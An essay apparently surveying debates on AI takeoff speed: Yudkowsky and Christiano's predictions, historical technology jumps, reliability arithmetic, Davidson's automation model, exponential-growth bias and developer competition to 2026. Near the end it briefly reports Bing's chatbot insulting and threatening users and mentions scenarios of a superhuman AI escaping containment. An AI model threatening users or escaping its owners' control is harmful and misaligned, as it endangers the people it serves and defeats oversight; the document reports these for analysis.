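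Yudkowsky thought that what evolution had been selecting for made no difference to the argument about chimpanzees. A modest number of genetic changes had produced an animal whose brain, shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals, could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that similar steps must exist among the possible designs for a mind, and that AI researchers might come across one. He found it plausible that general ability would first appear in a weak form, as Christiano predicted. But he thought developers might then give the weak system a hundred times more compute, and that it could become dangerous in less than five years.

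That last reply assumes that the hundredfold increase is possible. A company that has been training only small experimental systems could manage it, but a company already using most of the chips it can buy could not, unless it found a method that needed far less compute. The reply therefore depends on the hardware overhang discussed in the earlier debates. The more money developers have already spent on compute, the harder it is for one of them to surprise the others by scaling up.

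### Crowds and secrets

Christiano's argument from money works only if investors know where to put it. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret", meaning a truth that people could discover but few have. If the route to powerful AI is a secret, a small team might spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. While the Wright brothers were building their aeroplane, the world spent a great deal on transport but hardly any of it on work like theirs. Yudkowsky described AlphaGo's makers as a team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips, while other firms in the industry were investing billions in improving other kinds of software.

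Christiano partly agreed. He expected large jumps in neglected areas and small ones where many well-funded teams had already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought important inventions usually came from just outside the areas where most people were working. He could still imagine powerful AI coming from a race among dozens of competitors, and he expected everybody to die in that case too.

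By 2021, much of the disagreement about gradual progress was about whether the systems that eventually mattered would be the ones attracting the money. Observers can partly check this as it happens. Christiano's condition has held so far if the most capable systems have kept coming from the largest and most heavily funded line of research, and it fails if a system from a neglected line suddenly beats them.

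Yudkowsky's separate doubts about public alarm are harder to answer. The Covid-19 pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments let drug regulators keep to their usual pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. He argued that if somebody had flown a small plane into a building and killed a hundred people a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the reaction would not have been a scaled-down version of the reaction to those attacks. These examples count against Christiano's expectation that people would be alarmed, but much less against his expectation that they would invest, because an investor can profit from a trend without being alarmed by it.

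### How often technologies jump

Yudkowsky's examples show that sudden jumps are possible, and Christiano relied on a general impression that they are rare. Neither of them counted the jumps, but AI Impacts had done so in its study of past technologies. The study measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In the researchers' example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention is 95 years early.

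The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them worth at least a century of progress. Many occurred in trends so short or erratic that a departure meant little, and Grace counts only ten events that clearly put a measure a century or more ahead:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
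- the SS Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even so, Grace found jumps more common than she had expected. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, clear jump. Such jumps occurred on average about once per trend per thousand years, which would give a typical trend a 1 percent chance of one in any decade. That rate is a poor guide to the present because most of the jumps came after 1800 and the early records are sparse.

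Jumps were much more common in some types of measure than in others. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which is closer to the purpose of the whole effort, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features had 73 jumps, 32 of them large, while the six trends in performance had only two, neither large. This gives some support to Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, that qualities jump when nobody is mainly trying to improve them. However, six trends is a very small sample, and the researchers had not chosen them at random.

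Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that nuclear weapons were a jump. In energy released per kilogram of explosive, they were about 7,000 years ahead of trend, one of the largest jumps on record. They were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar, so someone who tracked only that measure might have seen nothing unusual, although the evidence on cost is weak.

A jump can also be foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole way. That aeroplane crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. If the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Grace thinks anyone following rockets in the 1950s could have predicted a jump in how fast a weapon could be delivered between continents, since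 a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to get that far. The missile was about 500 years ahead of the old trend. So even if Yudkowsky were right that AI would cross a threshold abruptly, people watching the right quantity might have seen it approaching.

The study looked at only two measures of AI progress. The strength of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and its largest lead over the trend was about four years, in 2008. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old.

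The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. From a quick look at the data, Grace suggests that a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. If so, even a moderate jump in AI would be a warning, and a forecaster who treated it as a one-off would adjust too slowly.

### Output as the wrong measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to the four-year test without rejecting gradual progress. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI might cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but each may require different abilities and come after a different delay.

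To raise world output noticeably, AI must do millions of jobs more cheaply than people, and companies must design products and build factories. But an AI that advised a political faction could be worth having even if it cost a million dollars a day. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many products take to spread. A government might also keep its best systems secret, so they would never affect the market. Kokotajlo argued that the two dates could differ for many such reasons, so anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why. He didn't claim that any one of these scenarios would happen.

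He described two futures in which the four-year test gives the wrong answer. In one, profitable AI products alarm everybody for years, but adoption is so slow that growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent with no period at around 30 percent. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although there was plenty of warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a single human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon wins over or neutralises its opponents. It is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as gradual.

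Kokotajlo's historical evidence was weaker. European states controlled most of the Americas and the main sea routes by 1700, while he dated the clear rise in world growth to about 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied that growth in the leading countries was already remarkable by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. Growth in a few advanced countries may also be a better statistic than world output, since growth should speed up there first.

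Output has other faults as an early signal. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, cited research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that a major technology can lower growth at first, while businesses pay to reorganise around it. A statistic based on the cost of a typical set of purchases can also hide large differences in AI capability. Suppose the set costs $100, and half of that goes on things AI can make. An AI that cuts the price of that half by a factor of ten brings the total to $55, while a vastly more capable AI that cuts it by a factor of a thousand brings the total to $50.05.

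Kokotajlo preferred to ask whether small failures would come before large ones, whether the leading AI systems would differ from one another, whether many people would be worried, whether several projects would be close to the front, and how strange the world would look. He admitted that these questions set no precise threshold, so although they are more relevant than Christiano's test, their answers are much easier to dispute afterwards. He liked a suggestion from a commenter named Ofer to add foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds transformative AI when most influential people think it very unlikely within a year. He also agreed with a reader that AI companies' share prices would be a significantly better guide than world output, though still not a great one.

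Christiano was not persuaded. Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano still expected economic growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products and could put each version to use before a much better one existed. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but did not change his mind. His objection weakens the case for using output as a warning sign more than it weakens the idea of a visible race, because developers can spend heavily and compete for chips long before AI noticeably affects total output.

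### What each side predicted

In the chat, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying AI had surprised people like Christiano, without stating his own expectations beforehand. They spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending before AI transforms the world | Grows from about $100 billion a year on hardware and $10 billion on AI to trillions | His model almost rules this out |
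| World growth of 10 percent in one year, before any catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, though not impossible |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model | Starts below $10 million a year, then doubles every year | Stagnation for five years or mass adoption within two would not surprise him much |
| AI at about human level | Needs about a year to become twice as impactful | A strange prototype could go straight to ending the world |
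| Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips | Its large markup shrinks | No prediction |

Christiano's spending forecast comes closest to describing the race. He imagined soaring valuations of AI companies paying for research and new computing clusters, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, and buyers "bidding up prices of inputs crazily". Investors hoping for future profit would supply most of the money, although he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions as well. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He was describing the period in which AI begins to automate AI research and gave no dates, so the forecast can be checked only against the order of events.

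For the next few years, however, Christiano expected compute to get cheaper. He believed that Nvidia was selling chips at ten times their cost and that competitors would erode this markup, though more expensive silicon would cancel part of the fall in price. He had already acted on a version of this view by moving his money from Nvidia to other semiconductor companies, and had lost out, since over the previous year their shares had risen 50 percent and Nvidia's 70 percent. His forecast could also refer to either the price of a chip or the price per computation, and the price per computation usually falls anyway. Still, a reader who trusted Christiano in 2021 would have expected several years of falling prices, and a scramble for chips only later.

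The Codex forecast is the easiest to check. The path Christiano sketched stays below $320 million in its sixth year, since that figure is five doublings from $10 million. In September 2021 he thought Codex was not yet useful, and he expected a series of slightly less bad programming assistants. The nearest Yudkowsky came to an economic prediction of his own was that if any AI product did take a big leap in income, it would be in a lightly regulated business such as programming or artificial companions.

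They didn't agree on a bet that night. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back ordinary products until the end, so, like Christiano, he didn't expect a sudden fortune from AI. Most of what he did expect would happen too late for anyone to collect on a bet, which isn't evidence that he was wrong. Years of gradual progress would therefore support Christiano's view only to the extent that Yudkowsky's view made such progress less likely.

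Christiano later tried to quantify this by asking how much money AI would earn before growth became explosive. On the gradual view, general AI systems would reach tens of trillions of dollars a year first. The fast view was vaguer, so he spread its probability evenly over the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. He guessed 2023 revenue at around $1 billion, two steps up. AI was almost certain to get that far on the gradual view, but had only a two-thirds chance on the fast view. Someone who started with a one-third probability of a fast takeoff, as Christiano did, should therefore have lowered it to 25 percent. At $100 billion, four steps up, it would fall to about 14 percent.

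A critic who expected a fast takeoff objected to others attributing this prediction to him. He said his view was about a kind of AI that did not exist yet and implied nothing about language model sales, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He added that the first billion dollars had never been in doubt, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s.

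Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI systems will not transform the world first, and so must expect revenue from those systems to stop growing at some level. The critic is probably right about the first billion dollars, which both views allowed for. But his defence that revenue could plateau at $100 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion becomes harder to believe each time revenue passes one of those figures.

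## How steady improvement can look sudden

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI itself would jump, but in the invented story about insurance letters, the program improved only in small steps and still surprised the lawyers. Smooth progress can surprise people for simple arithmetical reasons, and their poor intuition for growth can add to the surprise.

### Tasks with many steps

Booking a trip or fixing a program takes a series of steps, and one bad mistake can spoil the result. Suppose an AI system has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and cannot fix mistakes. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t. If it gets 10 percent of steps wrong, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. In this table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

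| Error per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Below 0.01% | 6 steps |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 94% | 78% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 0.625% | 97% | 88% | 53% | 110 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the length of task a system can complete keeps growing even as the gains in its single-step accuracy shrink. Someone who measured only single steps would see accuracy go from 90 percent to 95, 97.5 and 98.75, and might conclude that progress was running out. But by the paper's formula, success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is single-step accuracy, so each halving of a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can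 complete.

Suppose a woman needs an hour to do the 20-step task herself. Checking the AI's work takes her 40 minutes, and if she finds a mistake she has to do the whole task herself. She would spend 93 minutes on average with the first version of the system, and 78, 64 and 53 with the next three, so she ignores the first three versions and uses the fourth every day. A colleague who can check the work in ten minutes would have started with the second version, and someone with a 100-step task may still be waiting. Each of them experiences a sudden change, but the developer's sales grow gradually as the system becomes worth using for one group of customers after another. A whole profession would change at once only if most of its members had similar tasks and took about as long to check the AI's work.

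Reliability on real tasks follows a roughly similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated the length of task each model could complete with 50 percent reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability were four to six times shorter. Both lengths doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a customer who needs 80 percent reliability on a task has to wait 14 to 18 months after a model first reaches 50 percent.

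Customers who need higher reliability wait longer for AI they can use. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. On that assumption, AI agents reach 90 percent reliability on a task about two years after they reach 50 percent, and 99 percent about two years after that. A hospital that needs 99 percent could therefore see impressive demonstrations for about four years before it could use the agents.

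Ord withdrew the assumption in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Two curves now fit the data about equally well, but the tasks a model can do with 99 percent reliability are one-twentieth as long on one curve as on the other. So nobody can predict with much confidence when models will be reliable enough for the hospital.

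Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even the falling risk may be an illusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes, about 95 percent of the attempts that haven't failed are on the lower-risk tasks, so the average has dropped to 1.5 percent, although no single task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk falls within tasks or only the mix of tasks changes. Zhao's results for five leading models on one version of METR's test suite are evidence against a constant or falling risk within tasks, but they rest on assumptions that the data cannot check. On a newer version, the answer depends on how researchers obtained the human completion times.

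Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each common five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, they told the models which word to look up, and the models added its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. The researchers confirmed this by planting false answers in the record of earlier turns.

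DeepSeek-V3, answering without written working, could not manage four steps in a single turn. R1, a version that reasons in writing first, managed over 100. By the simple formula, the error per step fell from at least 16 percent to less than 0.7 percent, more than four halvings at once. This shows that progress can skip rows of the table with one change of method, although the comparison exaggerates the gain for ordinary users, who could already ask a model to write out its working.

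### A small part of a growing total

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow quickly for years without visibly affecting total output, then soon dominate it. The essay concludes that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

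In the simplest version, AI and people do the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose human output stays at 100, while AI output starts at about 1 percent of that and triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of the total in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
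| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but an economist who watches only total output sees a slightly good year, then a boom, and then unprecedented growth.

Total output doubles in the fifth year. Over the previous four years, it rises from 101.2 to 200, or 98 percent, so this takeoff narrowly fails the test and counts as fast. A reply to the essay, evidently by Christiano, points out that human output would be growing too. If it grows by 3 percent a year, total output rises by about 119 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as gradual.

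The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. With the same 3 percent growth in human output, total output more than triples in the preceding four years if AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, but rises by only about 67 percent if AI output grows fourfold. The dividing line is about 3.2-fold, so the test gives opposite labels to growth of 3.1-fold and 3.3-fold, even though people living through them would hardly notice the difference. Neither would be fast by the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts quotes. Bostrom reserved "fast" for a takeoff lasting minutes to days and called one lasting months or years "moderate".

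This explains why Christiano could become less confident that his test for a slow takeoff would be met without expecting AI progress to be any less continuous. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but he now assigned almost all of it to cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10 percent to scenarios resembling "teleportation", where AI would seem to skip the stages in between.

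He thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which by simple arithmetic suggests a fast takeoff. But he expected several things to slow it down. AI and people may produce more together than separately, as when a translator works with an AI assistant, so AI would start to raise output before it could replace anyone. Computers also take time to build, even with plenty of AI workers, and investment cannot keep multiplying once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers may, however, speed up takeoff by putting a large part of their AI to work on AI research, where a few million human-equivalents would matter much sooner than in the whole economy.

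One percent of world output is about $1 trillion a year, so the AI industry would already be enormous by the first row of the table, and investors would have seen its sales triple repeatedly for years.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The tripling example keeps AI's growth rate constant. In Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, the rate itself rises because AI does some of the work of improving AI. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority.

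Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to train the second kind of AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He based the estimate only loosely on evidence from biology and machine learning.

He then estimated how fast developers would cover that distance. In his model, the effective compute in the largest training run is software quality multiplied by the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent. If in one year software became twice as good, a dollar bought 25 percent more computation, and spending doubled, effective compute would grow fivefold (2 × 1.25 × 2).

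Davidson expected that, without help from AI, growth would be about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold later, once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. That averages about one tenfold step every two years, so four steps take eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to about twelve years. Davidson then let AI take over part of the research on software and chips, and part of the wider economy, which funds training. That cut the time to about five years.

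In an invented example, the first tenfold step takes two years, the next two take a year each, and the last takes six months. If each step lets AI automate another 20 percent of tasks, the share rises from 20 to 40 percent in the first two years and from 80 to 100 percent in the last six months. Someone who judged the pace by the first step would expect the last one to take two years instead of six months.

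Davidson also ran the model many times, varying the uncertain quantities. Here are the results, along with his own probabilities, which he adjusted by eye to allow for sudden jumps and delays that the model leaves out.

| Chance that the transition takes no longer | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
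| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The simulation's figures apply only if AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. For AI research tasks alone, the median is longer, at 4.3 years, because AI can automate 20 percent of them earlier. Davidson also guessed that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

In most of the transitions that took under a year, a developer could close a small gap in effective compute by spending more, or AI was already doing much of the research. Suppose full automation needs only ten times the effective compute of the largest training run, which uses 2 percent of the world's AI chips. A developer that gets 20 percent of the chips could then reach full automation without a better chip or a new idea. To outsiders this would look like a leap in technology, although someone who tracked chip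 purchases might have seen it coming.

The model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, so it cannot show whether they will jump. It also leaves out data and the time organisations take to adopt AI. If organisations adopt AI slowly, people may first notice it in their own work when it can already do most of that work, so the change would feel more sudden than the improvement in the technology.

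The three-year median also starts from a point most people would find extraordinary, when AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks. Much of the growth he expected people to be able to see comes before the three years begin.

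### Guessing how things grow

Even people who have the right figures tend to misjudge exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes a definition of this error as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions" when judging them by intuition, and notes that people with an advanced education in mathematics make it too.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) describes a March 2020 experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or technology. The students read that a country had 974 cases of a disease. One group was told that cases were growing by 26 percent a day and had to guess the number after 30 days without a calculator. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90 percent of the group guessed too low. If the country had kept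 adding 253 cases a day, as it did on the first day, it would have had about 8,600 after 30 days, so the median guess was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it, but the wording made a large difference. When students read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate of growth, the median guess rose to 256,000. When students were asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was exactly right. If this carries over to AI, "When will it be able to do my job?" may be a better question than "What will it be able to do in five years?"

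A study in the United States that same month comes closer to explaining why growth can feel like a sudden jump. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. People who picture growth as a straight line may therefore find the early figures disappointing and the later ones shocking. Some participants may not have followed the news, but that alone wouldn't obviously produce errors in opposite directions.

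More data would not necessarily help people predict exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Willem Wagenaar and Han Timmers describe earlier experiments in which people seemed to apply a constant growth rate that was far too low, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a quantity doubles every year, someone using a fifth of the exponent would expect it to grow by about 15 percent a year and be four times its original size after ten years. It would actually be 1,024 times its original size.

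Exponential change may be easier to believe when the numbers fall than when they rise. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives the example of an index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975 and is on course for 22,026 in 1980. Many readers find the same index much less surprising when it runs backwards, from 22,026 down to 3. An AI developer could likewise report the same progress as another halving of errors per step or another doubling of task length, and readers might react quite differently.

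Simple instructions can reduce the bias. In another study by Lammers and colleagues, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then guessed the number 15 days later. People who first made four guesses for the days in between gave final answers 173 percent higher than those who did not.

In most of these experiments, participants were told the growth rate or shown a regular series, but nobody can assure an investor that AI will keep improving at last year's rate. Growth can slow, as it does when an epidemic runs out of people to infect, so a low guess about AI may reflect reasonable doubt about whether the trend will last.

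### Telling a felt jump from a real one

A defender of gradual progress has so many explanations available that one will fit almost any surprise. Perhaps errors per step had been falling, or AI's share of output was too small to notice, or people misread the figures. Each explanation needs its own evidence from before the surprise.

When a system suddenly succeeds at a task with many steps, testing earlier versions on shorter pieces of the task can show whether they were already improving. In the first table, success on 5 steps rises from 59 percent to 77, 88 and 94, so such tests would have revealed the improvement. If one version failed even the short pieces and the next completed the whole task, the system itself improved suddenly. The change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 may be a real jump by this standard, at least for models that must answer in a single turn. Estimating how many years of progress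 it represented would require knowing how fast the error rate had been falling before.

AI's share of output is easier to check, because one can look at AI output separately. Suppose AI output tripled every year for several years until it reached 1.2 percent of human output, then equalled human output a year later. On the old trend that would have taken four years, so AI would be three years early. Its small share of the total could not explain that difference.

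Davidson's account requires AI to be doing a growing share of AI research before progress speeds up. His feedback loop could not explain a leap that came while people were still doing nearly all the research. Effective compute is a less reliable guide because it includes better methods. A forecaster could describe any breakthrough afterwards as a large rise in effective compute, making a jump look like ordinary movement along the curve. To avoid this, forecasters need to estimate effective compute before the breakthrough happens.

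If people's forecasts were far too low, we need to compare them with something that doesn't rely on intuition, such as a trend line drawn in advance, to tell whether the people were at fault. They were if the line was about right, but they have a better excuse if it was also far too low.

It is hard to know which curve to extend into the future. METR's researchers saw exponential growth in the length of tasks that models could complete. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth had already passed. Their aim was to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to make one of their own. Curves that are nearly identical over the past can give very different predictions for the next two years, and once the outcome is known, someone can nearly always find a curve that fits it.

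## Competition among developers from ChatGPT to 2026

Companies announce products and publish accounts, so their rivalry is easier to date than AI progress. The best evidence of rivalry is one company reacting to another, which budgets alone rarely show.

### When the race became visible

Long before ChatGPT, OpenAI warned in its April 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety work. It promised to stop competing with another careful project, and help it, if that project came close to AGI first. The charter was public, but it gave no date for the race and did not say that one had started.

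In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that December. The email became public only in 2024, through a lawsuit.

By mid-February 2023, anyone following the news could see that AI companies were pushing one another to move faster. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had invented the key technologies behind it, but according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay on the state of the industry, the product took Google entirely by surprise. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, announced a further investment in January 2023. On 7 February, a day after Google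 announced its own chatbot, Bard, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bing's chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had a chatbot called Claude before ChatGPT came out, but even a careful outsider would have missed this major competitor at the time. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* notes that the first version of Claude was only a private research preview. Anthropic released Claude more widely in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

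Capital spending was a slower sign. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. Meta's spending fell that year. Alphabet's then rose to $52.5 billion in 2024. In May 2023, the chip supplier Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the next quarter, while analysts had expected about $7 billion. Investors who followed Nvidia would have seen the scramble at least half a year before it appeared in its customers' annual accounts.

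*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that by the spring of 2026, hundreds of AI startups had raised $100 million or more, but only five companies had been able to pay the billions needed to develop a leading model. The essay also says that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That looks too high, because the seven-month doubling time it gives elsewhere would produce growth of about 170-fold.

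The time between releases is a less reliable guide. OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra followed about 13 months later. The gaps between main versions therefore showed little acceleration until 2026, and OpenAI chooses which models get a new number. Clusters of releases are better evidence of rivalry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released leading models between 12 and 24 November 2025. About a week later, Altman declared his own code red and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

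Another sign was visible by March 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gave competition as one reason for not describing the model's size or training hardware. Leading American developers now rarely publish their methods.

The clearest case of a company changing its plans because of a rival came in January 2025, when Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek had released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Specialists had a month's warning. In late December DeepSeek had published a report on the model underlying R1, which put the computing cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. Some investors took the low cost to mean that developers would need fewer chips. Alphabet evidently disagreed, and in early February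 it announced that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025. That July the American government published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race* (2025).

### What forecasters missed

Some people who had thought about AI for years failed to imagine much of this. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, written in 2024, Lukas Gloor describes two developments he had not foreseen. One was that after ChatGPT, people who had paid no attention to AI suddenly got a sense of where it was heading, and politicians became willing to discuss its dangers. The other was the wide release of early general systems. Companies connected these systems to the internet themselves because customers would pay for them, whereas older discussions had focused heavily on whether a much stronger, superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer.

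Gloor thinks he made the same mistake in both cases. He had thought about one quantity and forgotten that changes in it would alter everything around it. He compares this with predicting that Covid would fill the hospitals while people kept eating in restaurants. A forecast of general but not yet superhuman AI should likewise have included companies selling it. He thinks no one could reasonably have been expected to describe the present kind of AI before GPT-2 appeared in 2019. But he thinks a ChatGPT moment became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have given observers well over two years' notice.

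Kaj Sotala replied that he had always had something like this among his default scenarios. He pointed to his 2015 survey with Yampolskiy and to chapter 22 of a 2018 book. A diagram in that chapter showed escape as only one way for an AI to get out, and an irrelevant one if its owners released it. He admitted that he had not foreseen how companies would release models. He also remembered making the argument in online comments that he could no longer find, but only the dated publications are good evidence of foresight.

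Others brought up Christiano, whose view of gradual progress implied that AI would be useful and highly visible well before the end. Gloor answered that he had read one of Christiano's scenarios several times and given it a significant probability, but had never asked how the world of 2021 would turn into the one it described. If he had, he thinks he would have realised that there would probably be no single moment when someone built the first AGI and had to keep it in a box.

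One reader thought the whole exercise suffered from hindsight. Politicians could have concluded from ChatGPT that AI was helpful and easy to control. Industry leaders might then have kept quiet about extinction, and Britain might have held a summit on innovation instead of its AI Safety Summit of 2023. This is a good objection to calling the public awakening predictable, because it depended partly on what a fairly small number of worried people chose to do. The objection is weaker for wide release, because an ordinary desire for profit was enough to bring that about.

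Another commenter argued that people who imagine disasters tend to underestimate how much others will react to danger once they see it, a more general error he calls sleepwalk bias. The models of AI races may contain the same error, since the teams in them never have a scare before the final disaster.

### Did pressure override caution?

The 2013 race model predicted that a developer would take less care when a rival was close behind. Microsoft's hurried launch of Bing's chatbot fits this prediction, as does a clause in OpenAI's safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But the rules also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more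 protective than the rival.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. The signatories are well placed to know about competitive pressure, but a general statement can't show which precautions any company would have taken without rivals.

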